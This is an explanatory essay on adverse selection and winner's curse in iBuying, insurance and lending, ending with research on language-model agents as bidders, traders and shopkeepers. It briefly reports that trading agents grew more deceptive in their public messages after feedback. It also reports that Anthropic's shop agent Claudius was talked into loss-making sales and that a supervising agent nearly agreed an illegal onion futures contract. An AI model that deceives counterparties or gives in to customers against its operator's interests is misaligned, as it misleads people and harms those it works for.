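The homes that Zillow failed to buy can help distinguish adverse selection from failed forecasts. Many owners who refused an offer will have sold to someone else soon afterwards, and the deeds record the price. If Zillow's model was unbiased and the losses came from adverse selection, its errors should average about zero across all the homes it valued, with overestimates among the accepted offers and underestimates among the refused ones. If the forecasts failed, its valuations should be too high on average across all homes. In the acceptance model's base case, the average error on purchases is $4.0 with no bias and $5.3 with a bias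 of $3, which would be hard to tell apart using purchases alone. Across all offers, the average errors are zero and $3.

The share of owners who accepted Zillow's offers would also help show whether the offers were too generous. In June 2021, the typical listed home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Zillow data cited by Buchak and colleagues. Owners had less reason to accept a lower price for a quick sale, so the acceptance rate should have fallen. If it rose, the offers had probably become too generous, either because the model overvalued homes or because someone had raised the offers. The number of purchases is weaker evidence because it also rises when more owners ask for an offer.

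More than one of these explanations can be true, and some of the problems they describe make each other worse. A renovation delay does little harm if prices keep rising as forecast, but if the forecast is wrong, the delay gives prices more time to move away from it. Raising offers attracts more sellers, so the company then needs more renovation crews. Delays explain why revenue arrived late, but Zillow attributed the write-down to paying too much for homes, so delays alone don't fit its announcement well.

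Barton's explanation is also incomplete, because other companies were buying in the same unpredictable market. Buchak and colleagues write that Zillow's rivals appear to have cut their purchases in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding. In their model, any instant buyer in a market that fast and uncertain has to shrink or lose money. Most instant buyers had already suspended purchases early in the pandemic, which showed that they could stop.

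The comparison suggests that Zillow chose its volume and that this choice increased its losses. It doesn't show why each house lost money, since a company that buys fewer houses loses less under all four explanations. Buchak and colleagues applied their model to the episode after it was over and decline to speculate about why Zillow chose to expand, but they think conditions favored adverse selection. Failed forecasts have the most direct support, which comes from the company's own accounts, but those accounts would look much the same if managers had raised the offers.

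Zillow may also have affected the prices it was trying to predict, because it published home valuations that owners could see when setting an asking price. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models this kind of feedback between a pricing algorithm and the people who use it.

### Opendoor and the trouble with early margins

Opendoor was the largest buyer in the deeds data and charged sellers an average fee of about 7.5% in those years. Seru told Kiger that Opendoor and Redfin had mostly bought standard houses and earned a modest gross profit. Redfin closed its home-buying business in 2022.

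Competition was reducing resale gains well before the pandemic. *Do iBuyers make fair market offers* (2019), from the property news site Inman, found that the median gain between an instant buyer's purchase and its resale fell by one percentage point between January and September 2019, a large part of a 5% spread. Inman attributes the fall to the companies getting better at offering close to market value and to Zillow's arrival, which led both Zillow and Opendoor to offer more in pursuit of market share.

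A gross profit on each house has also not been enough to make the companies profitable. According to Piskorski's figures, Opendoor, like Zillow, has generally had a net loss of 5% to 15% of revenue. He adds that such firms are still growing and that Amazon also took years to make steady profits. The comparison is limited because growth doesn't reduce the average loss per house from selection, though it does spread the cost of software and offices over more houses.

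An instant buyer's early resales can overstate how much it has improved. Matvos and colleagues found that hard-to-value houses earn lower returns and take longer to sell. The first houses resold from any month's purchases are therefore likely to be the most profitable, and the average margin for that month's group falls as the rest sell.

Suppose a company buys 100 equally priced houses in one month. It sells 50 in the first three months at a margin of 6%, 25 in the next three at 3%, and the last 25 later at a loss of 4%. These sale times are based on the deeds data, in which about half of the houses sold within three months and three-quarters within six. The average margin on the houses sold is 6% after three months, 5% after six, and 2.75% once all have sold. If the company changes its pricing and then compares the new group's first three months with an old group's final result, it will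 see an improvement of more than three points even if the new pricing had no effect.

A fair comparison uses groups of houses of the same age and with the same share sold. It should also subtract the change in local house prices, which can raise margins even if the company is not choosing houses any better. If the newer group is much smaller, the company may have gone back to the houses that are easiest to value. That may well be sensible, but it does not make the model more accurate, and the gain may disappear when the company expands again.

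Outsiders can do much of this work using deeds, which give the date and price of each purchase and resale. Buchak and colleagues identified the companies by searching for the names of their subsidiaries. An analyst could use the same method to follow every house that Opendoor bought in a given month, including unsold houses, which a margin on completed sales leaves out.

An outsider can use deeds to check whether the gap between a company's purchase and resale prices has widened, but can't tell whether the cause was better valuation, larger margins or a different group of sellers. Testing that requires knowing what the company spent on repairs, what its model estimated and which owners refused its offers, and only the company has those records.

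### Paying sellers according to the resale price

Instant buyers rely partly on what owners tell them, and owners have a reason to describe a house as better than it is. In *iBuyer vs Agent*, Zhang, Lu and Gui model this problem as a signaling game, in which one side knows something and the other has to judge it from what the first side says or does.

They find that an instant buyer can earn more than by arranging ordinary sales through agents if it has enough market power to resell its houses at competitive prices. Without that power, adverse selection may prevent it from breaking even. Buchak and colleagues' results suggest that instant buyers have had little advantage in reselling. The companies used the same listing services as other sellers, and the calibrated model implies that they found buyers at 94% of the rate other sellers did.

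Suppose half of the houses are worth $300,000 and half are worth $280,000, and all owners say that theirs is the better kind. Every owner would accept 3% below true value for a quick sale. A company that can't tell the houses apart might offer 3% below the average value, or $281,300. Owners of the better houses would refuse, because they want at least $291,000, so the company would buy only the worse houses and lose $1,300 on each. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues propose paying the seller in two parts, with a lower cash payment at once and a further payment that depends on the resale price.

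Now suppose the company pays $200,000 immediately and, after the resale, pays the owner the rest of the resale price minus a 3% fee on the full price. The owner of a better house receives $291,000 in total, and the owner of a worse one receives $271,600. If the delay doesn't bother them, both accept, and the company keeps 3% of each resale price before costs. Owners no longer gain anything by exaggerating the condition of their houses.

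The arrangement also moves some of the risk of a bad price forecast to the seller, whose second payment shrinks if the market falls before the resale. This would have protected a company in Zillow's position, but it weakens the service owners are paying for, since they no longer get the whole sum quickly or know what it will be. A family that needs all of its money for the next house may refuse. Sellers would also have to trust the company to repair and market the house well, because their second payment would depend on it.

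A more familiar remedy is to offer a menu of contracts and infer what each seller knows from the one they choose. Insurers do something similar when they offer a cheaper policy with a large deductible, which appeals mainly to people who expect few claims. Zhang and colleagues find that such menus can be expensive for an instant buyer and may reduce its profit if it has little market power. Their case study of major American housing markets indicates that resale-linked payments could raise instant buyers' profits substantially.

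## Insurers and lenders: how outdated prices attract the worst risks

Insurers and lenders also use formulas to set prices for customers who may know more than they do about the risk. Unlike buyers, who lose money by paying too much, insurers and lenders lose it by charging too little. Raising prices to stop these losses also changes who takes the policies and loans, and therefore what they cost to provide.

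### How a higher premium can leave costlier customers

Suppose five people are considering the same insurance policy. Their expected claims for the year are $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500, and each will pay up to $50 more than their own expected claims to avoid the uncertainty. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges $300, the average for all five.

The two cheapest customers would pay at most $150 and $250, so they refuse. The other three buy, and their claims average $400, so the insurer loses $100 on each customer. If it raises the premium to $400 the next year, the $300 customer leaves too, and average claims rise to $450. If it then charges $450, the remaining two stay and the insurer breaks even. The three people without insurance would each have paid $50 more than they cost to insure.

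Each new premium was correct for the previous year's customers. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, point out that this kind of repricing is fairly common in health insurance. In some markets it continues until nobody buys, which economists call a death spiral.

The extra $50 plays the same role as the seller's discount in the acceptance model. If each person would pay $200 more than their expected claims, all five would buy at $300 and the insurer would break even, even though it couldn't tell them apart.

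Better information about customers doesn't always help. In one of Einav and Finkelstein's examples, an insurer that charges everyone the same price can cover the whole population at a price of 6.2. When insurers price men and women separately, women pay 5 but men pay 8. The lowest-risk men cost 4 to insure, but they go uninsured because they would pay at most 7.5.

### Contracts that sort customers

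Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that customers may reveal their own risk if insurers offer a choice of policies. Suppose careful drivers have a 10% chance each year of a crash costing $10,000, and risky drivers have a 30% chance. An insurer sells full cover for $3,000, the average yearly cost of insuring a risky driver. It also sells a $200 policy with a deductible, which means the customer pays the first $8,000 of a loss. The insurer pays the other $2,000 after a crash, so the $200 price covers its average cost if only careful drivers buy this policy.

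A risky driver who switched to the cheap policy would save $2,800 in premium and pay an average of $2,400 in deductibles. The driver would gain $400 on average but face a 30% chance of an $8,000 bill. Risky drivers who would pay more than $400 to avoid that risk keep full cover, while careful drivers take the cheap policy, so each group pays its own costs.

The deductible has to be large for this to work. With a $5,000 deductible and a premium of $500, a risky driver would gain an average of $1,000 by switching, and the insurer would lose the same amount on each one who did. The sorting therefore disadvantages careful drivers, who can't buy full cover at a price that reflects their own risk.

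The arrangement can also break down. If only one driver in ten is risky, full cover for everyone costs an average of $1,200. Many careful drivers would prefer that to the $200 policy, so a rival could win the whole market by offering only that policy. Another insurer could then take the careful drivers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that such a market may have no set of offers that lasts.

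### Testing for selection by changing the price

When insurers offer a menu of contracts, researchers can run a simple test for adverse selection by checking whether people who choose more cover make more claims. However, people with more cover may also take less care, which economists call moral hazard, and this would produce the same result.

Einav and Finkelstein recommend testing for adverse selection by varying the price of a single policy and tracking buyers' average cost. In the five-person example, three people buy at a premium of $350, with total expected claims of $1,200. At $250 a fourth joins, and the total rises to $1,400. The extra customer costs $200, half the average of the first three, which shows adverse selection. If the extra customers cost more than the average, raising the price would lower the average cost. Everyone compared has the same policy, so moral hazard doesn't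 distort the result, although people who buy cover because they plan to be less careful still count as selection.

To measure how its prices affect which customers it attracts, an insurer in a changing market has to charge different prices at the same time to randomly chosen customers who look alike. If it compares claims at this year's price with claims at last year's, a rise in repair costs will look like a change in its customers.

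Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2008), in *Estimating welfare in insurance markets using variation in prices*, applied the method to health insurance for employees of the aluminum company Alcoa. They found adverse selection but estimated that it reduced overall welfare only slightly.

### Harvard's health plans

Until 1995, Harvard University paid much of the extra cost when an employee chose a more generous health plan. The most generous was a preferred provider organization (PPO) run by Blue Cross/Blue Shield, which gave members a wide choice of doctors. The health maintenance organizations (HMOs) were cheaper but restricted that choice. Harvard then began contributing the same amount to every plan, so employees had to pay the whole difference. Cutler and Reber (1998) studied the effects in *Paying for Health Insurance*.

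For a family, the PPO cost about $500 a year more than an HMO in 1994, $1,000 more in 1995 and $2,000 more in 1996. Its share of enrolled employees fell from about 20% to 8%. Two unions, representing about 3,000 of Harvard's 10,000 full-time employees, accepted the new rules a year late, so the employees they represented served as a comparison group. In 1995 the PPO's share fell by four percentage points among employees under the new rules and hardly changed among the others.

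The PPO lost money in 1995, and Blue Cross/Blue Shield raised its premium by about 16% after inflation. Members who then left had spent 20% less than the PPO's average in 1995, and those who stayed had spent 11% more. On these figures, the departures alone offset about two-thirds of the increase. The PPO lost money again in 1996 and closed within three years of the reform.

A pricing mistake started the same process at BayState, an HMO run by the same insurer. BayState cut its premium in 1995 to compete under the new rules but didn't cut its costs, and lost money. When it raised the premium by 16% the next year, two-thirds of its members left. They had used 23% fewer services than the average member, which implies that the remaining third had used about 46% more. The 16% increase couldn't cover that extra use, and BayState closed too.

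Age explained a large part of the selection. Harvard could observe employees' ages but didn't vary its contribution by age, so employees didn't need secret knowledge for any of this to happen. If a pricing formula leaves out a fact that affects costs, the result is the same as if the insurer couldn't observe it.

Cutler and Reber estimate that adverse selection cost society 2% to 4% of baseline health spending. Harvard itself gained overall, because competition between the plans cut its premiums by 5% to 8%, mostly at the expense of insurers' profits.

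Adverse selection doesn't always end in a death spiral. The Incidental Economist's *Not all adverse selection leads to a death spiral* explains that an HMO's pool also gets worse when people join from a more generous plan. This raises the HMO's premium and can stop the gap between the two plans' premiums from widening. At Harvard, people leaving the PPO at the end of 1994 were likely to spend about 15% more than the average HMO member, but the HMOs already had 80% of enrolled employees, so the newcomers had little effect on the HMOs' average costs.

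### Why some markets show little selection

*Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) found no sign that, among French drivers with less than three years' experience, those who bought more cover were riskier. Alma Cohen's *Asymmetric Information and Learning* (2003) examined about 216,000 policies from an Israeli motor insurer and found the same for equally new drivers. But among all the insurer's customers, those who chose a low deductible made about 20% more claims than those with the regular one. Cohen counted only claims above the regular deductible, which both groups could make.

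Cohen's explanation is that new drivers don't yet know how risky they are, so they have no advantage over the insurer. The difference also faded among longer-standing customers, as the insurer learned from their claims. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because *Do the Better Insured Cause More Damage?* found no evidence of selection among senior drivers in the Netherlands, who have had decades to learn how risky they are. That study accounted for Dutch insurers adjusting premiums to each driver's claims record, and that record may already capture most of what a driver knows.

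People also differ in how much they dislike risk. Cautious people may buy more insurance and also take more care, so the customers with the most coverage can be the cheapest to insure. Einav and Finkelstein cite evidence of this "advantageous selection" in American insurance for long-term care. An insurer therefore can't assume that raising its price will leave it with riskier customers, or rely on an estimate of the effect from another market.

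### How a premium goes out of date

Motor insurers usually fix the price of a policy for 12 months. Suppose an insurer sets its premiums each January using the previous year's claims. The average claim in its data dates from the middle of last year. It sells the average policy in the middle of this year, and the average claim on that policy comes six months later, about 18 months after the average claim in its data. If claims costs grow by 12% a year and the insurer has allowed for 5%, it will pay about 10% more in claims than planned. In Israel and many American states, insurers must also file their rates or pricing formulas with a regulator. If filing adds six months, the insurer will pay about 14% more than planned.

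An insurer that underprices every customer by the same amount is cheaper for good and bad risks alike. Selection gets worse when costs change by different amounts for different customers and a rival's model reflects the difference. Suppose claims average £400 a year for every car, then rise by 10% for older cars and 40% for newer ones, which are harder to repair. Half of the cars are newer, so the average rises by 25%, to £500. Ignoring expenses and profit, one insurer forecasts the new average and charges everyone £500, while a rival with a more recent pricing model charges £440 for older cars and £560 for newer ones. The first insurer gets only the newer cars and loses £60 on each, even though its forecast for the whole market was right.

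A rival may be able to attract an insurer's low-risk customers without a better model. *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* (Kong, Layton and Shepard, 2023) shows that when low-risk customers are also the most sensitive to price, insurers can attract them by cutting prices. This competition can leave few insurers in the market.

Price-comparison sites strengthen the effect because they show each customer the cheapest quote, which often comes from the insurer that most underestimated that customer's claims. This is a winner's curse in which the lowest price wins, and an outdated model makes it worse, as it did for the reseller in the pallet auction.

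Suppose five insurers each estimate a driver's claims, add £50 to set a price, and the driver buys the cheapest policy. Their errors are independent and spread evenly between £60 too low and £60 too high. If claims rise by £30 per driver and only one insurer fails to update its model, its share of customers rises from 20% to 45%, and its average profit of £10 per customer becomes a loss of nearly £10.

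### British motor insurance from 2021 to 2024

*Motor Insurance Claims Analysis* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses data from 12 motor insurers that together have over half of the private market.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 policies | 10.6 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Average cost of a claim | £2,629 | £3,106 | £3,293 |
| Claims cost per policy | £278 | £360 | £391 |
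| Average premium | £418 | £427 | £545 |

In 2022 the claims cost per policy rose by about 30%, but premiums rose by only 2%. Roughly two-thirds of the rise in claims costs came from costlier claims, and the rest came from more frequent claims as traffic recovered from the pandemic. From 2019 to 2023, damage to cars and other property caused most of the extra cost. The FCA attributes this to slower repairs, more complex vehicles and a shortage of skilled labor.

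Insurers measure underwriting results with the combined ratio, which is claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums. A ratio above 100% means a loss before investment and other income. EY (2023) calculated that the British motor market's ratio rose from 96.6% in 2021 to 109.5% in 2022.

Higher premiums in 2023 didn't end the losses immediately, because an insurer earns each premium gradually over the following 12 months. If insurers sold policies evenly through the year, the average premium they earned in 2023 was about halfway between the 2022 and 2023 figures, or £486. Claims of £391 were 80% of that, and expenses took another 20% to 23%. Premiums kept rising, to an average of £619 in the first half of 2024.

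Direct Line, one of the largest British motor insurers, did worse than the market. Its motor combined ratio rose from 92.4% in 2021 to 114.7% in 2022, according to Interactive Investor. Its acting chief executive, Jon Greenwood, said claims inflation "remained ahead of our expectations throughout the year", according to Morningstar. Direct Line Group (2024) blamed the motor business's £319.6 million operating loss in 2023 on policies it had sold too cheaply in 2022 and the first half of 2023.

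Direct Line responded by raising its average motor premium 37% in the year to the last quarter of 2023. It also upgraded its core pricing models, took action on unprofitable groups of customers, tightened its fraud checks and introduced a new model for setting prices on comparison sites. Those sites brought in 39% of its motor premiums in 2023, according to Direct Line Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023*. The company estimated that the motor policies it had sold since August 2023 would earn a margin above 10%.

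Direct Line's claims data show the delay. Ordinary motor claims rose from 75.6% of premiums in the first half of 2022 to 84.3% in the second half and 89.8% in the first half of 2023, before falling to 84.0%. Direct Line lost motor customers as it raised prices, but its claims ratio improved, so any worsening of the pool had less effect than the higher premiums, whereas at BayState the worsening had more effect.

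Most of the market's loss came from drift. Motor insurance is compulsory in Britain, so a risky driver who leaves one insurer has to find another or drive illegally. Selection can therefore move claims costs between insurers, but it can't raise the market's total. The FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance* likewise concludes that costs outside insurers' control were a significant cause of the premium rises.

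Selection may explain part of the difference between insurers. From 2021 to 2022, Direct Line's combined ratio rose by 22.3 points and the market's by 12.9. The 9.4-point gap could reflect riskier customers, slower repricing or new FCA rules. From January 2022, these rules banned "price walking", or charging existing customers more than new ones, which had helped some insurers fund cheap introductory offers. S&P Global reported an analyst's view that the rules had not heavily affected Admiral, one of Direct Line's main rivals.

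Admiral's results support slow repricing as an explanation. Admiral Group says it raised prices before others in 2022, yet its customer numbers still grew by 11% and it made a profit of £469 million. In 2023, its profit rose by 23%, and profit at Sabre, a smaller rival, rose by 69%, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Insurer Direct Line Posts Operating Loss* (2024). But an insurer that reprices early loses some customers to slower rivals, and these accounts alone can't show which customers moved.

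### Comparing new and renewing customers

An insurer can separate the two causes better with its own records. Higher repair costs affect new and renewing customers alike, while selection should mainly affect new ones, because the insurer knows less about them.

Cohen's later study of the same Israeli insurer, *Asymmetric Learning in Repeated Contracting* (2008), found that it kept 25% of new customers' premiums after paying their claims. It kept 31% of the premiums from customers in their second year, 35% from those in their third, and over 40% after that. Customers with bad claims records were more likely to leave, and Israeli insurers didn't share records, so a driver could hide past accidents by switching.

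A numerical example illustrates her model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. The 200 who made a claim last year will cost an average of £400 each next year, and the other 800 will average £300. Eighty of the claim-free drivers switch insurers for unrelated reasons, such as moving house, and 100 of those with claims switch and conceal them. The new insurer gets 180 applicants who all report clean records but will cost an average of £356. If it trusts their applications and charges £300, it loses an average of £56 on each. If it charges £356, the old insurer can charge its remaining claim-free customers almost as much and keep most of the £56 difference as profit.

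Sharing some records doesn't necessarily remove this advantage. *A Test of Asymmetric Learning in Competitive Insurance With Partial Information Sharing* found that an insurer in Singapore, where companies share part of their information, also made higher profits from repeat customers.

A new insurer has only new customers, so its early claims ratio can be worse than an established rival's even with an equally good pricing model. The ratio may then improve as risky customers leave, even if the model does not.

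New customers normally cost more than renewing ones, so the evidence of worsening selection is a wider gap between the two groups. Suppose that last year renewing customers' claims came to 100% of the model's forecast and new customers' claims to 106%. This year the figures are 118% and 131%. The 18-point rise among renewing customers is an estimate of drift. The gap has grown from 6 points to 13, so worse selection may explain up to 7 points of the 25-point rise among new customers. Comparing claims with forecasts works better than comparing profits, because insurers often give new customers discounts.

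Renewing customers are an imperfect benchmark after a large price rise, since those who cost the least to insure may have left. The insurer can check this, as Blue Cross/Blue Shield did at Harvard, by comparing the earlier claims of customers who left with those of customers who stayed. It also has to compare policies of the same age, because new policies have had less time to produce claims.

### Loans won against rivals

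Lenders have similar problems with interest rates. Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss argued in 1981 that a higher rate can drive away safe borrowers, who expect to repay in full, and encourage the rest to take bigger risks. A pricing mistake can also last longer than in motor insurance, because a lender can't raise the rate on a fixed-rate loan during its term.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $10,000 at 10% interest. Its own funding costs 4%, and when a borrower defaults it receives no interest and recovers half of the loan. If a share p of borrowers default, its average profit per loan is

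10,000 × [0.10(1 − p) − 0.5p − 0.04] = 600 − 6,000p.

At the 6% default rate its model predicts, the lender makes $240 per loan. At 10% it only breaks even.

If defaults exceed the lender's forecast, it can look for the cause by comparing borrowers who asked nobody else for a quote with those who chose its offer over others. Suppose the model predicted a 6% default rate for both groups. If both default at 10%, the likely cause is drift, such as a weaker economy. If the first group defaults at 6% and the second at 10%, the lender is probably winning the borrowers whose risk it underestimates most. Raising every rate would then overcharge the first group.

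Some borrowers with only one offer don't belong in the first group, because they applied elsewhere and were turned down, perhaps by a lender that knew something worrying about them. Their defaults would make selection look like drift. The lender therefore has to record whether each borrower applied elsewhere, as well as how many offers they received.

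## How AI language-model agents fare as buyers, bidders and traders

Home-buying companies, insurers and lenders set prices by formula, using recorded facts such as a house's floor area or a driver's age. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can read a listing, search the web, question the seller and agree on a price in ordinary language without anyone first fitting a pricing formula. But the agent still has to estimate what things are worth, and its estimate can be outdated or come from someone with an interest in the deal.

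### Where the agent's picture of the market comes from

A model's training text ends at a cutoff date, usually months before its release, and people keep using the model long afterwards. In January 2026, Galanis ran trading experiments that included a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 (*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, 2026). Anything that model had learned about prices was at least 17 months old. Its outdated knowledge did no harm in the experiments, because Galanis gave the traders all the facts they needed, but it would matter to an agent that valued laptops from memory. If laptop prices fall by 20% a year and the agent's knowledge is 18 months old, it will value a laptop at $400 when the current price is about $286. If prices rise instead, an agent that sells laptops will sell them for too little.

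Searching the web for current prices solves part of this problem. But many pages show asking prices, and overpriced goods stay listed for longer. Suppose sellers list equal numbers of laptops at $380 and $460 each day, and the $380 laptops sell in a day while the $460 ones take 20 days. On a typical day, 20 of every 21 listings are priced at $460. The average asking price is about $456, although the average sale price is $420.

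In many deals, the agent's main source of information is the counterparty. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes markets in which a customer's agent doesn't know at first which businesses can meet a request, or at what price. The agent finds out by asking the businesses' agents, which have a reason to make their offers sound good.

A language model also keeps no memory between calls, so its operator has to include any record of past deals in the prompt, the text sent to the model each time. The order of that record can matter. In *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025), six agents running on Alibaba's Qwen models repeatedly decided whether to attend a conference. Attending was worth more to each agent if more of the others went, so each had to predict the turnout from past prices and turnouts. When the added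 value from others attending was small, the predictions moved towards the correct level if the price rose steadily from round to round, but not if prices came in random order.

When the benefit of company was large, the agents still expected about four people at the highest price. Liu and colleagues calculate that only one should attend, and call the difference "AI optimism". But their payoff formula also allows a turnout of four at that price, because if everyone expects four people, exactly four find it worthwhile to go. The effect of ordering is therefore a firmer result than the optimism. It suggests that an operator should check whether an agent's forecasts change when the same past deals appear in a different order.

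### Bidding against copies of itself

Common-value auctions test whether an agent allows for the winner's curse. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) simulated auctions in which every bidder used the same language model. Each bidder received the rules, a private estimate of the item's value and an instruction to maximize its expected profit before bidding. The latest version of the study, from September 2026, reports results as the number of GPT-4o bidders rose from four to seven.

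| Bidders | Average winner profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit | Average winner profit, second-price | Winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so it bears the whole cost of its overestimate. In a second-price auction it pays the runner-up's bid, which protects it unless a second bidder also bids too much. With six or seven bidders, a second bidder overbids often enough that the average winner loses money.

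GPT-4o did bid below its estimates. In the study's standard common-value auction, the item is worth between 20 and 29, and an estimate can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. If the same error range applied here and the highest estimate always won, the winner's estimate was too high by an average of 12 with four bidders and 15 with seven. The losses then imply that winners bid about 9 below their estimates with four bidders, which was too little to avoid a loss, and hardly changed that margin with seven.

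A newer model made smaller bidding errors than an older one, but didn't eliminate them. Shah and colleagues measured how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark, on a scale that allows comparison between auction types. In first-price common-value auctions with three bidders, the error was 60% for GPT-4o and 30% for GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering. In second-price auctions, the figures were 41% and 15%. Human bidders in earlier laboratory studies had errors of about 48% in first-price auctions and 18% in second-price auctions.

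When each bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to it, GPT-5-mini's average error was below 1.4%, so it could follow auction rules and work out a profitable bid. Its difficulty was specific to items of uncertain common value, where a bidder has to consider what winning implies about its estimate.

The size of the improvement is less certain because GPT-4o's error in first-price auctions varied from 39% to 60%, depending on a setting that controls how random its answers are.

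Shah and colleagues also changed the prompt, but only for auctions in which bidders knew their own values. They described a second-price auction as one in which the price rises on a clock and each bid is the price at which the bidder drops out. This cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% but raised Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0% to 9.3%. These results don't show whether a prompt that explains the winner's curse would prevent losses in common-value auctions.

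In another test, experience didn't make GPT-4o's bids more accurate either. The model bid in 15 successive auctions and saw all the bids and its own profit after each one, but its average error in the first-price auctions was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five.

### Working out what other traders know

An agent can also learn from other traders' prices if it can work out why they set them. Galanis tested this with teams of three agents trading a contract that paid £1 if a company's profits exceeded a target and nothing otherwise. The payout depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed a million. No trader knew all three, but together they knew enough to be certain of the payout.

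The agents took turns trading with an automated dealer, which used a formula to adjust its price as they bought and sold. A trader interested only in the current round should move the price to its own estimate of the probability of "yes". The next trader can then use that price as evidence.

In the easiest version, each agent knew whether one of three facts was true, and the contract paid if at least two were. All three were true. The first trader should set the price at £0.75, because there is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two facts is also true. The second can infer from this price that the first trader's fact is true and, knowing that its own is too, move the price to £1.

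In the hardest version, each agent knew two of the three facts, and the contract paid only if exactly two were true. All three were true again, so the right price was zero. The first agent sees two true facts, doesn't know whether the third is true, and sets the price at £0.50. The second does the same. If the fact hidden from the third agent had been false, one of the first two would have moved the price to zero or £1. The third agent should therefore infer from the two prices of £0.50 that all three facts are true, and sell until the price reaches zero.

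The first experiment had 1,772 markets and twelve teams, eight using a single model and four using a mixture. The models ranged from small ones that run on a local computer to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The median market probability for the right answer was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, about 0.75 in the next, and 0.5 in the hardest, no better than chance. Galanis notes that people tend to fail at a similar point, since most manage only one or two steps of reasoning about what others know.

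In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right price.

| Version | Four most capable teams, January | New models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 22% | 17% |

The newer models did better except in the hardest version, where they mostly avoided being confidently wrong. Among all twelve January teams, 30% of the hardest markets ended close to the wrong answer and 38% ended near 0.5. With the April models, 10% ended close to the wrong answer and 66% ended near 0.5. A trader loses less when the price ends near 0.5 than when it ends close to the wrong answer, but anyone else who relies on that price learns nothing from it.

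Galanis ran another 1,728 markets with the January models after telling them which conditions had helped earlier traders and which had not. This feedback made no detectable difference to accuracy, but the agents became more deceptive in their public messages. Allowing more rounds or telling agents to plan ahead didn't help either.

### A price change that the agents could read about

A language-model agent can respond to a change as soon as someone describes it, whereas many older programs have to learn by trial and error. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated households with solar panels selling spare electricity to their neighbors. The electricity company bought power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sold it at 20, so neighbors both gained by trading with each other at any price in between.

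Ten buyers and ten sellers bid in each of 100 rounds. Agents running on GPT-5-mini traded successfully from the start. A simple learning algorithm, which usually repeated the bid that had earned the most and sometimes tried another at random, took about 40 rounds to catch up.

Lotfi and colleagues then raised both of the company's prices by 7 cents, to 17 and 27, and split the market equally among the language model, the trained algorithm and a program that bid at random. The language-model agents did about as well as before. The algorithm kept favoring bids that had worked at the old prices and did worse than random bidding.

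The random bidder's success explains much of this result. That bidder chose bids between the new limits of 17 and 27 cents, which were also in the language model's prompt, while the algorithm had only its record of the old market. The experiment therefore shows how useful it is to tell an agent that prices have moved, but it doesn't test whether the agent would notice by itself.

The language-model buyers also did badly when everyone used the same model. Sellers kept asking for more, and over the 100 rounds the price rose from about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to 18, above the theoretical equilibrium of 15. Buyers accepted because the electricity company charged 20 cents, but their saving fell from about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2.

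### Running a shop

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that Claudius was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that staff goaded Claudius into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

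These losses came from persuasion and mistakes. The staff needed no private information about tungsten to talk Claudius into a bad price, and Claudius didn't always check what it had paid for its stock.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and showed Claudius what each item in stock had cost. It also gave Claudius a web browser and told it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic considers the research step one of the most effective changes, but it also says that staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so customers had become easier to deal with.

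A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Some later requests came closer to adverse selection. A product engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large January purchase of onions. The chief executive agent found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at the midpoint, $0.65. The shop would pay the difference if the January price was higher, which at $0.80 would have cost it $60. Someone who knew more about onion prices could have used that knowledge to decide whether to sign, while the shop relied on a quick search. The agents canceled the plan only after another employee told them that American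 law has banned onion futures since 1958.

Staff also tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Gold has a public price that changes throughout the day, so an agent that quotes a price from memory or an old web page gives customers the same free option that a slow dealer does. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems come from their training to be helpful, which leads them to treat customers like friends.

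### Choosing among many sellers

A buyer's agent can also lose money by comparing offers badly. Bansal and colleagues simulated a marketplace of synthetic customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but only when search worked ideally, and their results got much worse as the market grew.

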